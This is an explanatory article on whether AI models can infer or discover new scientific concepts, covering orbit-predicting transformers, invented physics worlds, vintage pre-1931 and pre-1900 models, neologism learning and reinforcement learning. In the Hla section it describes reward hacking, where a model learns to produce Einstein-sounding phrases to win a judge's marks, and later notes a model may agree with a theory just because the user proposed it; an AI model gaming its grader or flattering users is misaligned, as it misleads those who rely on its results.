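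A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on the objection about scale. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with a number attached to ten of them. The numbers were forces, but the prompt did not say so, and the models had to fill in the other 440. In one example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, with the star at the origin. The squared distance is

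$$26.06^2+7.01^2\approx 728.3.$$

The last position in the list is (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 656.5. Under Newton's law, the missing number is

$$2.908\times10^{-5}\times\frac{728.3}{656.5}\approx3.23\times10^{-5}.$$

Most of the models' predictions across five solar systems were poor. All three models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry it out. The experiment doesn't show which, because a model that spots the inverse-square pattern still has to do hundreds of calculations in one answer. A code interpreter would remove that difficulty. The models were also from 2025, and each was tested on only five systems. Still, the results make it harder to attribute the orbit network's failure to its size alone.

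### Two networks that did find the force

A different kind of network had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their large moons. The network treats each body as a point and has a component that calculates how one body affects another. After training, they applied symbolic regression to that component and obtained a formula equivalent to Newton's.

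Much of this success came from the network's design. As Vafa and colleagues point out, Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. It only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, because the design already assumed that forces exist, act between pairs of bodies and cause acceleration. This also made the search for a formula manageable. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), argues that symbolic regression on the raw data is hopeless for such problems, and becomes feasible only after a suitably constrained network has broken them into parts.

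Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked how little has to be built into a model. They returned to the transformer and first criticised how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training nothing links a token to its neighbours on the map. The links were still imperfect after training on 20 billion tokens. When Liu and colleagues estimated each token's true position from a weighted sum of the numbers that represent it, they recovered 86% of the variation. At that level of accuracy, a circular orbit comes out as a fuzzy cloud, which makes it harder to work out a force that depends on distance.

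They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable. The networks now predicted orbits well, but what they had learned was still closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's law of force. With a context of 100 past positions, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers gave the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (99.8% of the variation) and the force only roughly (about 90%).

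The last change was to cut the context to two positions. Newton's laws of motion explain why that can be enough. If a planet is at **r**₀ and then at **r**₁ after a short time Δ*t*, its next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_2\approx 2\mathbf r_1-\mathbf r_0+\mathbf a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where **a** is the acceleration at **r**₁. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Suppose the planet circles at a distance of 1, in units where the star's *GM* is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration of 1 towards the star pulls it back by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct position to three decimals. A network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of path, so it has to calculate the bend.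 Force was indeed readable from the inside of this network almost perfectly (99.9%), while the shape of the ellipse had become less clear (about 90%).

The result is striking, but Liu and colleagues used a much simpler setting than Vafa and colleagues did. Every planet in their orbit data circles a star of the same gravitational strength, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. A model needs a third position to work out the pull of an unfamiliar star, because two don't show how sharply the path bends. Liu and colleagues' test also leaves out the masses in Newton's formula. Reading the force from the network's internal numbers shows that the network contains the information, but this is weaker evidence than seeing the network use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network produces no equation and that they had to know what to look for.

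The short context also made predictions worse, so anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that fits ellipses. Preferring the force-based network requires a reason from outside the data, such as the expectation that a force will still apply when a second star passes by and the orbit stops being an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in such cases.

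| Network | What people decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues' transformer | To encode positions as separate tokens and give the network a long context | Accurate orbits, no consistent law of force |
| Liu and colleagues' transformer | To use numerical coordinates, add noise, limit the context to two positions and look inside for force | Internal numbers that follow the force, but no formula |
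| The graph network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* | To build in Newton's laws of motion, treat bodies in pairs, and search one component for a formula | Newton's law of gravitation |

None of these networks chose what to observe either. In all three cases, people handed over the positions, already measured from a sensible origin.

### Physics that contradicts the textbooks

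Large models were trained on so much physics that their answers to ordinary questions reveal little about how they reason. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, therefore described imaginary worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so *F* = *mv* replaces *F* = *ma*. In another, based on Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall faster and smoke rises toward its natural place. In the last, which Zhang calls Decay World, every measurable quantity in an isolated system shrinks by 1% per second.

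The models received ten or twelve observations in everyday language, but never the rules themselves. One observation, for example, was that a block stops the instant the pull on it ends. Each trial had four stages. The model proposed rules to explain the observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, used them to predict new cases, and checked its work for mistakes. Each stage was a new session that began with only the model's earlier answers. In the first stage, the model could not use words such as "mass", "velocity" and "gravity", even to deny that they applied. A trial passed if the rules, the rewritten version and all the predictions were correct. For the first two worlds, the rules also had to form a well-organised set.

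One question under *F* = *mv* involves a race between two blocks, one twice as heavy as the other, with the same steady push on each. Suppose the course is frictionless and 10 metres long, and both blocks start from rest.

| | If *F* = *mv* | If *F* = *ma* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the push on the light block | A speed of 2 m/s | An acceleration of 2 m/s² |
| Effect of the push on the heavy block | A speed of 1 m/s | An acceleration of 1 m/s² |
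| Time to travel a distance *s* | *s*/*v* | √(2*s*/*a*) |
| Light block's time | 5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Heavy block's time | 10 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Heavy block's time divided by the light block's | 2 | 1.41 |

The light block wins in both worlds, so naming the winner proves nothing. Only the ratio shows which rule a model has used.

Each of the three models attempted each world five times. In total, 6 of 15 trials passed under *F* = *mv*, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world, and none of 15 in Decay World. The samples are small, and Zhang uses the results only to describe these trials, without claiming that one model is reliably better than another.

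The pass rate for *F* = *mv* also understates how well the models predicted. In 14 of the 15 trials, all the predictions were correct. GPT-5.5 got the rules, the rewriting and the predictions right every time, and failed three trials because its list of rules was bloated or badly organised. Zhang writes that Gemini fell back on *F* = *ma* in four of its five trials, but in three of those four, its predictions were all correct for the *F* = *mv* world. Gemini made them from its own written rules, without seeing the observations. Ordinary physics would have given wrong answers, so those rules can't have been very far off.

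This is fairly good evidence that large models can do more than repeat the cases in their training data. From twelve short observations, the models worked out a rule that contradicts nearly every physics textbook, and applied it to new situations. But the rule resembles the way something moves when pulled through thick syrup, at a speed roughly proportional to the pull, and physicists have written a great deal about that. The models may have recognised a familiar kind of motion in an unfamiliar setting.

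Aristotle's physics is certainly in the training data, nearly always with the remark that it is wrong, so that world mostly tests whether a model can disregard the remark. Gemini passed no trials, Claude two and GPT-5.5 four. In some failures, the model clearly used modern physics. In one trial, Claude predicted how a feather would fall in a chamber without air, although Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible. Other failures depended on strict marking. Claude also lost marks for saying it would not assume that a feather falls just like an iron ball, because that statement mentioned the modern result.

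In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. None had the wrong direction, 37 had the right ratio and 23 did not. The perfect record on direction is not much of an achievement in a world where everything shrinks. The wrong ratios are more interesting. According to Zhang, the models typically treated energy as the thing that decays, and worked out the measured quantity from it. A spring that starts with a swing of 10 cm should, by the rule, have

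$$10\times0.99^{100}\approx3.7\text{ cm}$$

left after 100 seconds. The energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy lost 1% a second instead, the swing would lose only about half a percent, and 6.1 cm would remain.

However, the rule of this world is less clear than it sounds. The height a pendulum reaches is roughly proportional to the square of its sideways swing, so if the swing shrinks by 1% a second, the height shrinks by about 2%. Both are easy to measure with a ruler, but they can't both shrink by 1%. Depending on which quantity a question asks for, a model that applies ordinary geometry may therefore produce a "wrong" ratio that is no worse than the official one. The failures in the earlier stages are easier to interpret. Models most often failed the first stage because they could describe how the spring, the cooling cup, the spinning top and the orbiting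 marble each ran down, but missed that a single rate connects them.

The grading is also open to doubt, because language models did most of it. Two models graded each answer, and when they disagreed too often, a person settled the disputed cases. OpenAI's grader agreed with the person in 14 of the 17 disputed cases in Aristotle's world but in only 2 of 12 under *F* = *mv*, so using either grader alone would have changed the results.

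The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. Thirty trials contained at least one error in the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model reported none when it reviewed its answers. According to Zhang, the reviewing session included the model's earlier answers but not the original observations. Some errors are very hard to catch that way, because a rule that leaves out an observation looks sound if you haven't read the observation. Including the observations in the review would show how much of the problem lies in the test.

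## Giving a model a later concept in the prompt

Zhang's models inferred an unfamiliar law of motion from twelve observations in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or concept from its context alone. It is the easiest way to give a model something its training data lacked, since anyone can paste a newer document into a prompt. But a correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model learned something new, because it may have used a skill it already had. For example, a French speaker who sees "chat" paired with "cat" and "chien" with "dog" will translate "cheval" as "horse" because the pairs show that the task is translation, which the speaker could already do.

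### New functions and old ones

These cases are easier to tell apart in small networks, because researchers control all the training data. In a typical experiment, they train a transformer to predict the next output in many short lists of inputs and outputs, where each list comes from a different hidden function. They then test it on a list from a function that was not in the training data.

Suppose the training data included only three functions, *y* = *x*, *y* = 2*x* and *y* = 5*x*. The prompt then gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), which come from *y* = 3*x*. A network that can only choose among its old functions will weigh each slope *w*ᵢ by how well it fits. If it expects random errors with a variance of 1 in the outputs, its best estimate of the slope is

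$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-S_i/2}}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_j (y_j-w_i x_j)^2.$$

The squared errors *S* add up to 20, 5 and 20 for the three slopes, so the estimate is 2.00. More examples only make the network surer of 2. A network that has learned to fit any straight line, with a mild preference for small slopes, would instead calculate

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_j x_jy_j}{\sum_j x_j^2+1}=\frac{15}{6}=2.5.$$

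After twenty examples like these, its estimate is 2.94. So we should check whether extra examples bring the answers closer to the unfamiliar function.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found both behaviours in the same kind of network, using functions of eight numbers instead of one. Networks trained on a small set of functions behaved like the chooser and could not handle a new one. When the training set grew past a threshold, roughly 16,000 functions in their main experiment, the networks began to behave like the line-fitter and could handle functions that were not in their training set. This effect of task variety is one reason to expect more from a model trained on a very wide range of text.

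The line-fitter can still fit only straight lines. In *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?*, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on one or more families of functions. The networks did well on new functions from those families but failed in various ways on others. For example, a network trained on both linear functions and sine waves did not generalise to functions that blended the two. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any broad ability to generalise.

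Both experiments are old and used tiny networks. A current model has trained on far more families of functions and can also write out a fitting method step by step, which these networks could not do. I would therefore not infer a limit on today's systems from the results. For current models too, though, a concept can be new in its details but familiar in its general form. The first network had trained on straight lines, but none with a slope of 3. Zhang's law *F* = *mv* contradicts the textbooks, but it is only a proportionality, a relation that appears countless times in a model's training data.

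### A language from one book

Kalamang is a good language for testing whether a model can learn from its prompt, because fewer than 200 people, in western New Guinea, speak it and very little text in it exists online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models passages from the linguist Eline Visser's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

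A grammar book contains explanations of rules and example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. The models evidently learned words and patterns from the translations, and little from the explanations.

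The scoring may explain part of this. A score based on shared letters depends mostly on finding the right words, and a wrong ending lowers the score by only a few points. Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is correct, and found that a short summary of the language's grammatical features did help. The Kalamang results are good evidence that models can use a vocabulary they never trained on, but much weaker evidence about new concepts, since most of the sentences express things that English can express too. Visser's book is also free online, so a newer model may well have trained on it.

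### A model that stops at 1930

A vintage language model allows a harder test, because its training data lack whole fields of knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to that date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, lists two smaller models, Ranke-4B (4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens) and TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters, 54 billion tokens).

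Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The twin helps separate the effect of the old text from that of the model's size. It did better than talkie on most standard tests, though the two were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge.

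Bad scans probably explain some of the rest. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

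Some later facts got into talkie's training data anyway. When asked who was president in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws, with several wrong dates. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Their statement that vintage models are "contamination-free by construction" is therefore too strong. The leaks do not show that any text about programming got through, but anyone claiming that a particular concept was absent still has to check for it.

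Modern models also influenced the version of talkie that answers questions. The team first fine-tuned it on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during further training, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to refine its conversational style. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists, like a web article. The base model, which only continues text, had none of this training, so it is safer to use in tests of later ideas.

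### Writing Python from examples

Digital computers did not exist in 1930, and the programming language Python did not appear for another sixty years. Levine and colleagues tested vintage models and their modern twins on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and an exercise counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded (pass@100).

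The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. All of their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or slightly changed versions of an example in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. If *a* is 0 and *z* is 25, a letter at position *p* moves to

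$$q=(p+5)\bmod 26,$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that the alphabet starts again after *z*. The letter *x* is at 23, and 23 + 5 = 28, which leaves 2, or *c*. To decode, a program has to calculate

$$p=(q-5)\bmod 26.$$

For *c*, that gives 2 − 5 = −3, which is 23 modulo 26, or *x* again. talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus before the 5 to a minus.

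Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The prompt does specify in English that the second function should decode what the first has encoded, and old books contain plenty about ciphers and about subtraction undoing addition. On this reading, talkie connected that knowledge to a notation it had only just been shown.

A less generous reading is that the model copied the nearest example and varied it slightly. The line it copied has three plus or minus signs. A program that flipped one at random would choose the right one a third of the time, and would almost certainly do so at least once in 100 attempts. The test then picks out the attempt that works, so the model doesn't have to identify it.

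The one-character change also worked partly by luck, because talkie is unlikely to have known how Python handles remainders of negative numbers. In Python, the remainder of −3 after division by 26 is 23, but in C it is −3, so the same change would fail for every letter from *a* to *e*.

The share of single attempts that succeed would say more than pass@100. So would a control in which the second function is supposed to encode the message again. A model that understands the task should keep the plus. A harder cipher would help too, for example

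$$q=(3p+5)\bmod 26,\qquad p=9(q-5)\bmod 26.$$

Multiplying by 9 undoes multiplying by 3 because 9 × 3 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1. Changing the sign of 3 does not produce 9.

Even on the generous reading, talkie learned only a new notation, because the idea that subtraction undoes addition was already in its training data. Talkie is weak by current standards, so its failures on harder exercises are not strong evidence of a general limit. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the question-answering version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

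A larger vintage model would be more informative. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also said they could probably collect over a trillion tokens of old text. In mid-September their announcement still described the release as a hope, and *Chronologic*, published that month, tested only the 13-billion-parameter version.

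### Physics from before 1900

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he suggested at an AI summit in New Delhi training a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

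The 1911 cutoff is too late to test whether a model could take Einstein's most original step. In 1907 he realized that a person falling freely from a roof feels no gravity, an idea he later called the happiest thought of his life, and he soon published the resulting link between gravity and acceleration. The remaining work was still extremely hard, but a model with a library that runs to 1911 would be building on a principle it had read.

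Michael Hla (2026), in *Machina Mirabilis*, used an earlier cutoff, training a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 so that it would have seen neither relativity nor quantum theory. Training talkie took an estimated 47 times as much computation. Hla then described experimental observations in the prompt and asked the model to explain them. Some of its answers said that light comes in definite amounts of energy, and some connected gravity with acceleration.

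Hla himself doubts that these answers amount to discoveries. One of his worries is parroting, a serious possibility here because older physics contains ideas similar to both. Isaac Newton thought that light consisted of small particles. He also showed in the *Principia* (1687) that bodies accelerated equally in parallel directions move relative to one another as if nothing were acting on them, which is a good part of what Einstein later noticed about free fall.

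The observations in the prompt may also give the answer away. Suppose a prompt says that light can knock electrons out of a metal, that brighter light knocks out more of them without giving each one more energy, and that bluer light does give each one more energy. Einstein's 1905 explanation was that light of frequency *f* delivers its energy in packets of size *hf*, where *h* is a constant, so that an electron leaves with at most

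$$E=hf-\phi,$$

where *φ* is the energy needed to escape from the metal. The three observations already say that the energy per electron depends on colour and the number of electrons on brightness, so a fluent guess about packets is not very far away.

Choosing which observations go in the prompt gives the model a large hint. There are about 166 million ways to pick three observations from a list of 1,000, so someone who knows the answer and picks the three that matter supplies about 27 bits of information. A physicist in 1900 had to find them without that help. A fairer prompt would mix the decisive observations with many irrelevant ones. A useful control would reverse one of the decisive observations, for instance by saying that brighter light gives each electron more energy. If the model still proposed packets of light, it would not be reasoning from the observations.

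Hla's other doubts concern the training. He used modern models both in training and to judge the answers, and those models had already learned the later physics. A modern judge may give high marks to anything that sounds like Einstein, and a model trained on those marks can learn to produce such phrases without any theory behind them. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. Publishing all the answers, including the bad ones, and having physicists grade them without knowing which model wrote each would address some of these doubts. So far, the experiment shows that a small model can produce suggestive sentences when someone gives it the right facts.

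### Did general relativity need a leap?

Zahavy argues that such experiments will fail however large the model is, because Einstein's starting assumptions came from neither data nor logic. Induction could not supply them because the data gave little reason to revise Newton's theory, which predicted almost everything with great accuracy. The only known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Deduction could not supply them either, because it starts from assumptions. Einstein reached them by imagining what a person in an accelerating lift would feel, a step Zahavy calls a jump. Language models have no such sensations, so Zahavy expects the jump to require "world models", systems that simulate a physical environment and can act in it.

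Zahavy thinks that a current model could plausibly derive all of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks it could find an error like the one Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913. They came very close to the right equations, then rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed Einstein by two years.

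Recent results are consistent with that concession. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a test on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that required known methods. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and in several cases the physicists found that the mistake was in their own solution. Neither it nor the other models solved the remaining problem, which was to recover a differential equation from a curve. That task is closer to finding an explanation than to calculating, although the problem was also ambiguously worded.

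Zahavy's account of the data leaves out an odd coincidence. In Newton's theory, an object's mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls it and how strongly it resists being accelerated. Nothing in the theory requires these two masses to be equal, but by Einstein's time experiments had shown that they agree to within one part in a billion. If the ratio between them were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance of its landing that close to 1 would be one in a billion. A theory that requires the ratio to be 1 therefore makes the result a billion times more likely, which amounts to about 30 bits of evidence. Physicists could put the equality into Newton's equations by hand, so a learner that looks only at prediction errors would detect no problem, while one that also looks for unexplained coincidences would find a very large one.

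Zahavy partly anticipates this argument. He grants that Einstein might have been looking for a shorter description of nature, but replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. He argues that Einstein had to work through more complicated equations to reach it, and that a system trying to simplify would have kept Newton's theory and added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. This is a fair objection to a learner that accepts only changes that help immediately, but a model that reasons in its context can develop several complicated theories over many pages and compare them at the end.

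The lift is also less dependent on bodily sensation than Zahavy suggests. In a falling lift, a ball and the floor both accelerate downwards at *g*, so the ball's acceleration relative to the floor is

$$g-g=0,$$

and the ball floats. In a rocket far from any planet that accelerates upwards at *a*, a released ball has no force on it, and the floor rises to meet it at *a*. To someone inside, every ball falls at *a*, whatever its mass. A reader can follow all of this without having felt it. Einstein had never been in a rocket either.

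The strongest reply to Zahavy, though, is that the explanation had a precedent. When a carriage turns a corner, its passengers feel an outward force. At speed *v* on a curve of radius *r*, that force is *mv*²/*r*, which is proportional to each passenger's mass, as weight is. Physicists knew that it appears only because the carriage is accelerating. The idea that gravity might be the same kind of force therefore needed an analogy between two things already in mechanics textbooks. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, much as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent a cause with no precedent in language. If the explanation had a precedent, general relativity is a poor example of what he thinks they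 cannot do.

None of this shows that a model would make the connection unprompted. It would have to pick this coincidence out of thousands, then insist that the equivalence seen in falling balls also holds for light and clocks, which no experiment had yet shown. Existing experiments are too weak to show whether a model can do that. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends both historical tests such as Hassabis's and tests in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If models passed both but still produced nothing comparable in real physics, the reason might be that the remaining laws are too complicated or too hard to test. However, success in an artificial world should count for somewhat less, because its designers have to choose a law they can write down.

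Models can also fail when data is plentiful. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha tried an informal version of Kepler's problem. He simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star from an Earth-like planet. He removed the labels, told ChatGPT Pro that the roughly 15,000 readings came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and said that a very simple, almost geometrical rule lay behind them. The model ran for 67 minutes. At one point it considered a sum of two circular motions, which in effect describes a planet circling a sun, but it never reached ellipses, and its final report contained little about the planet.

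Panchekha thinks the model came close at one point, when it found a cycle of 2.1 years. He takes this for the length of the planet's orbit, which was the key to Kepler's method. But a Mars-like planet takes about 1.9 years to go round, and the model's figure fits a different cycle, the time between the planet's alignments with the Earth and the sun. The two are related by

$$\frac{1}{2.12}\approx 1-\frac{1}{1.89}.$$

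The model was therefore probably further from Kepler's step than it seemed. This was a single trial with a misleading cover story, and the model treated the readings, which were angles on a sphere, as positions on a flat sheet. Panchekha admits that he may have accidentally made the task too hard. He later told the model the answer, and after another 41 minutes it agreed that ellipses fitted well. Agreeing with a theory is much easier than finding it, and a model may also agree just because the user proposed it. Still, the task had plenty of data and a clear error to reduce, which is the kind of problem Zahavy says AI has mastered, and the model got stuck on the choice of shape.

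### Training a new word

All of these prompts describe a concept in existing words or show examples of it. John Hewitt and his colleagues tried giving the concept a new word, a method they call neologism learning. Hewitt explains in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that they show the model examples of the concept and adjust only the numbers that represent the new word until a request containing it produces similar examples. They then ask the model, in ordinary English, what the word means.

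In an early experiment, the examples were very terse, single-sentence answers. When the team asked Google's Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the new word, it offered "lack". They took this for a failure, but when they asked the model for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer", it replied with a few clipped words naming the main ingredients and an instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" described the examples better than the researchers' own description did. The word also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model.

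The team calls this check plug-in evaluation. If a model's description of its own behaviour is accurate, putting it in a prompt in place of the new word should have the same effect. The check matters because a description can sound right and be wrong. One of the longer descriptions seems at least partly wrong. The team trained a word on incorrect answers, and Gemma described such answers as incomplete and incoherent, with missing words or random characters, but an incorrect answer can be fluent. Hewitt also says that they do not know when this kind of self-description works.

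Because the rest of the network stays fixed, the new word can only trigger behaviour the model could already produce, as with the list of numbers that Wang and colleagues added wherever a code name appeared. The "lack" answers show that a model can use a distinction that English has no ordinary word for, so asking it for a definition is a poor way to find out which concepts it has. But a new word that works is evidence that the model already had the concept, or the parts needed to assemble it, before anyone trained the word.

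## Training a model by practice instead of examples

Hewitt's new words could only trigger abilities a model already had. Reinforcement learning might add new ones, because the model learns from its own attempts, graded by an outside checker, instead of from human examples. This kind of practice suits finding answers that follow from known rules but that nobody has worked out, such as the best reply to a chess opening or the proof of a theorem.

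### Attempt, check, reinforce, repeat

Suppose a model practises on a mathematics problem whose answer its trainers know. It writes eight solutions, and a program gives each one a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common training method turns the rewards into a score for each attempt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training slightly raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and slightly lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. The model then tries other problems with its slightly changed parameters, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

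If all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 99.2% chance of getting all eight wrong. A model also learns nothing from problems it always gets right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that, given the same number of practice attempts, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results for all three models in its experiments.

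AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, avoided this problem because every game of Go has a winner. It started with random moves. At each turn, its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead through about 1,600 continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network's own suggestion, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's move and the winner of the game. The improved network then guided the next search. Because the program always played itself, its opponent was never too strong to beat.

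After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered many standard openings and came to prefer some variations that human players had not used. It also learned some skills in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

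### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program can win games without having any concept a person could use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which succeeded AlphaGo Zero and learned chess by playing against itself.

1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one of them clearly stronger, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something that the weaker one lacked.
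2. In each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with ones its search had rejected. The network represents a position as a long list of numbers, **z**. The researchers looked for a list of weights **v**, most of them zero, such that **v** · **z** was at least as high at every step of the chosen continuation as in the rejected ones (or at least as low, if the plan was to avoid something). Each such list was a candidate concept.
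3. They used examples of each concept to train an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves, and tested it on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the network's representations of 17,184 positions from top human games, and then from the same number of positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games rebuilt better, which removed another 27.1%.

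Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each had 12 puzzles per phase, except for one who had 16, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
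| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, though one by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could have gained a few points just by learning that AlphaZero tends to play odd moves.

In a puzzle illustrating one such concept, the natural move puts White's bishop on a good square straight away. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, so that Black advances a pawn to drive it off, and then retreats it to the same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, which lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

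Human players already knew how to provoke a pawn move. Schut and colleagues think the new element is the slow queen sacrifice that this prepares. They say AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of chess. Locke would have called these compound ideas, but they still count as concepts that no human example taught, because AlphaZero had no human games to learn from.

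### Does practice add anything to a language model?

A language model begins its practice with what it has already learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that without this knowledge, a model would almost never write a solution worth rewarding, because it has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves. They add that the same knowledge limits which solutions the model tries.

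To find out whether practice gets a model past that limit, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt, the trained models did much better. With tens or hundreds, the original models, called base models, caught up and usually overtook them. In one run, a model with 7 billion parameters practised on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems:

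| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

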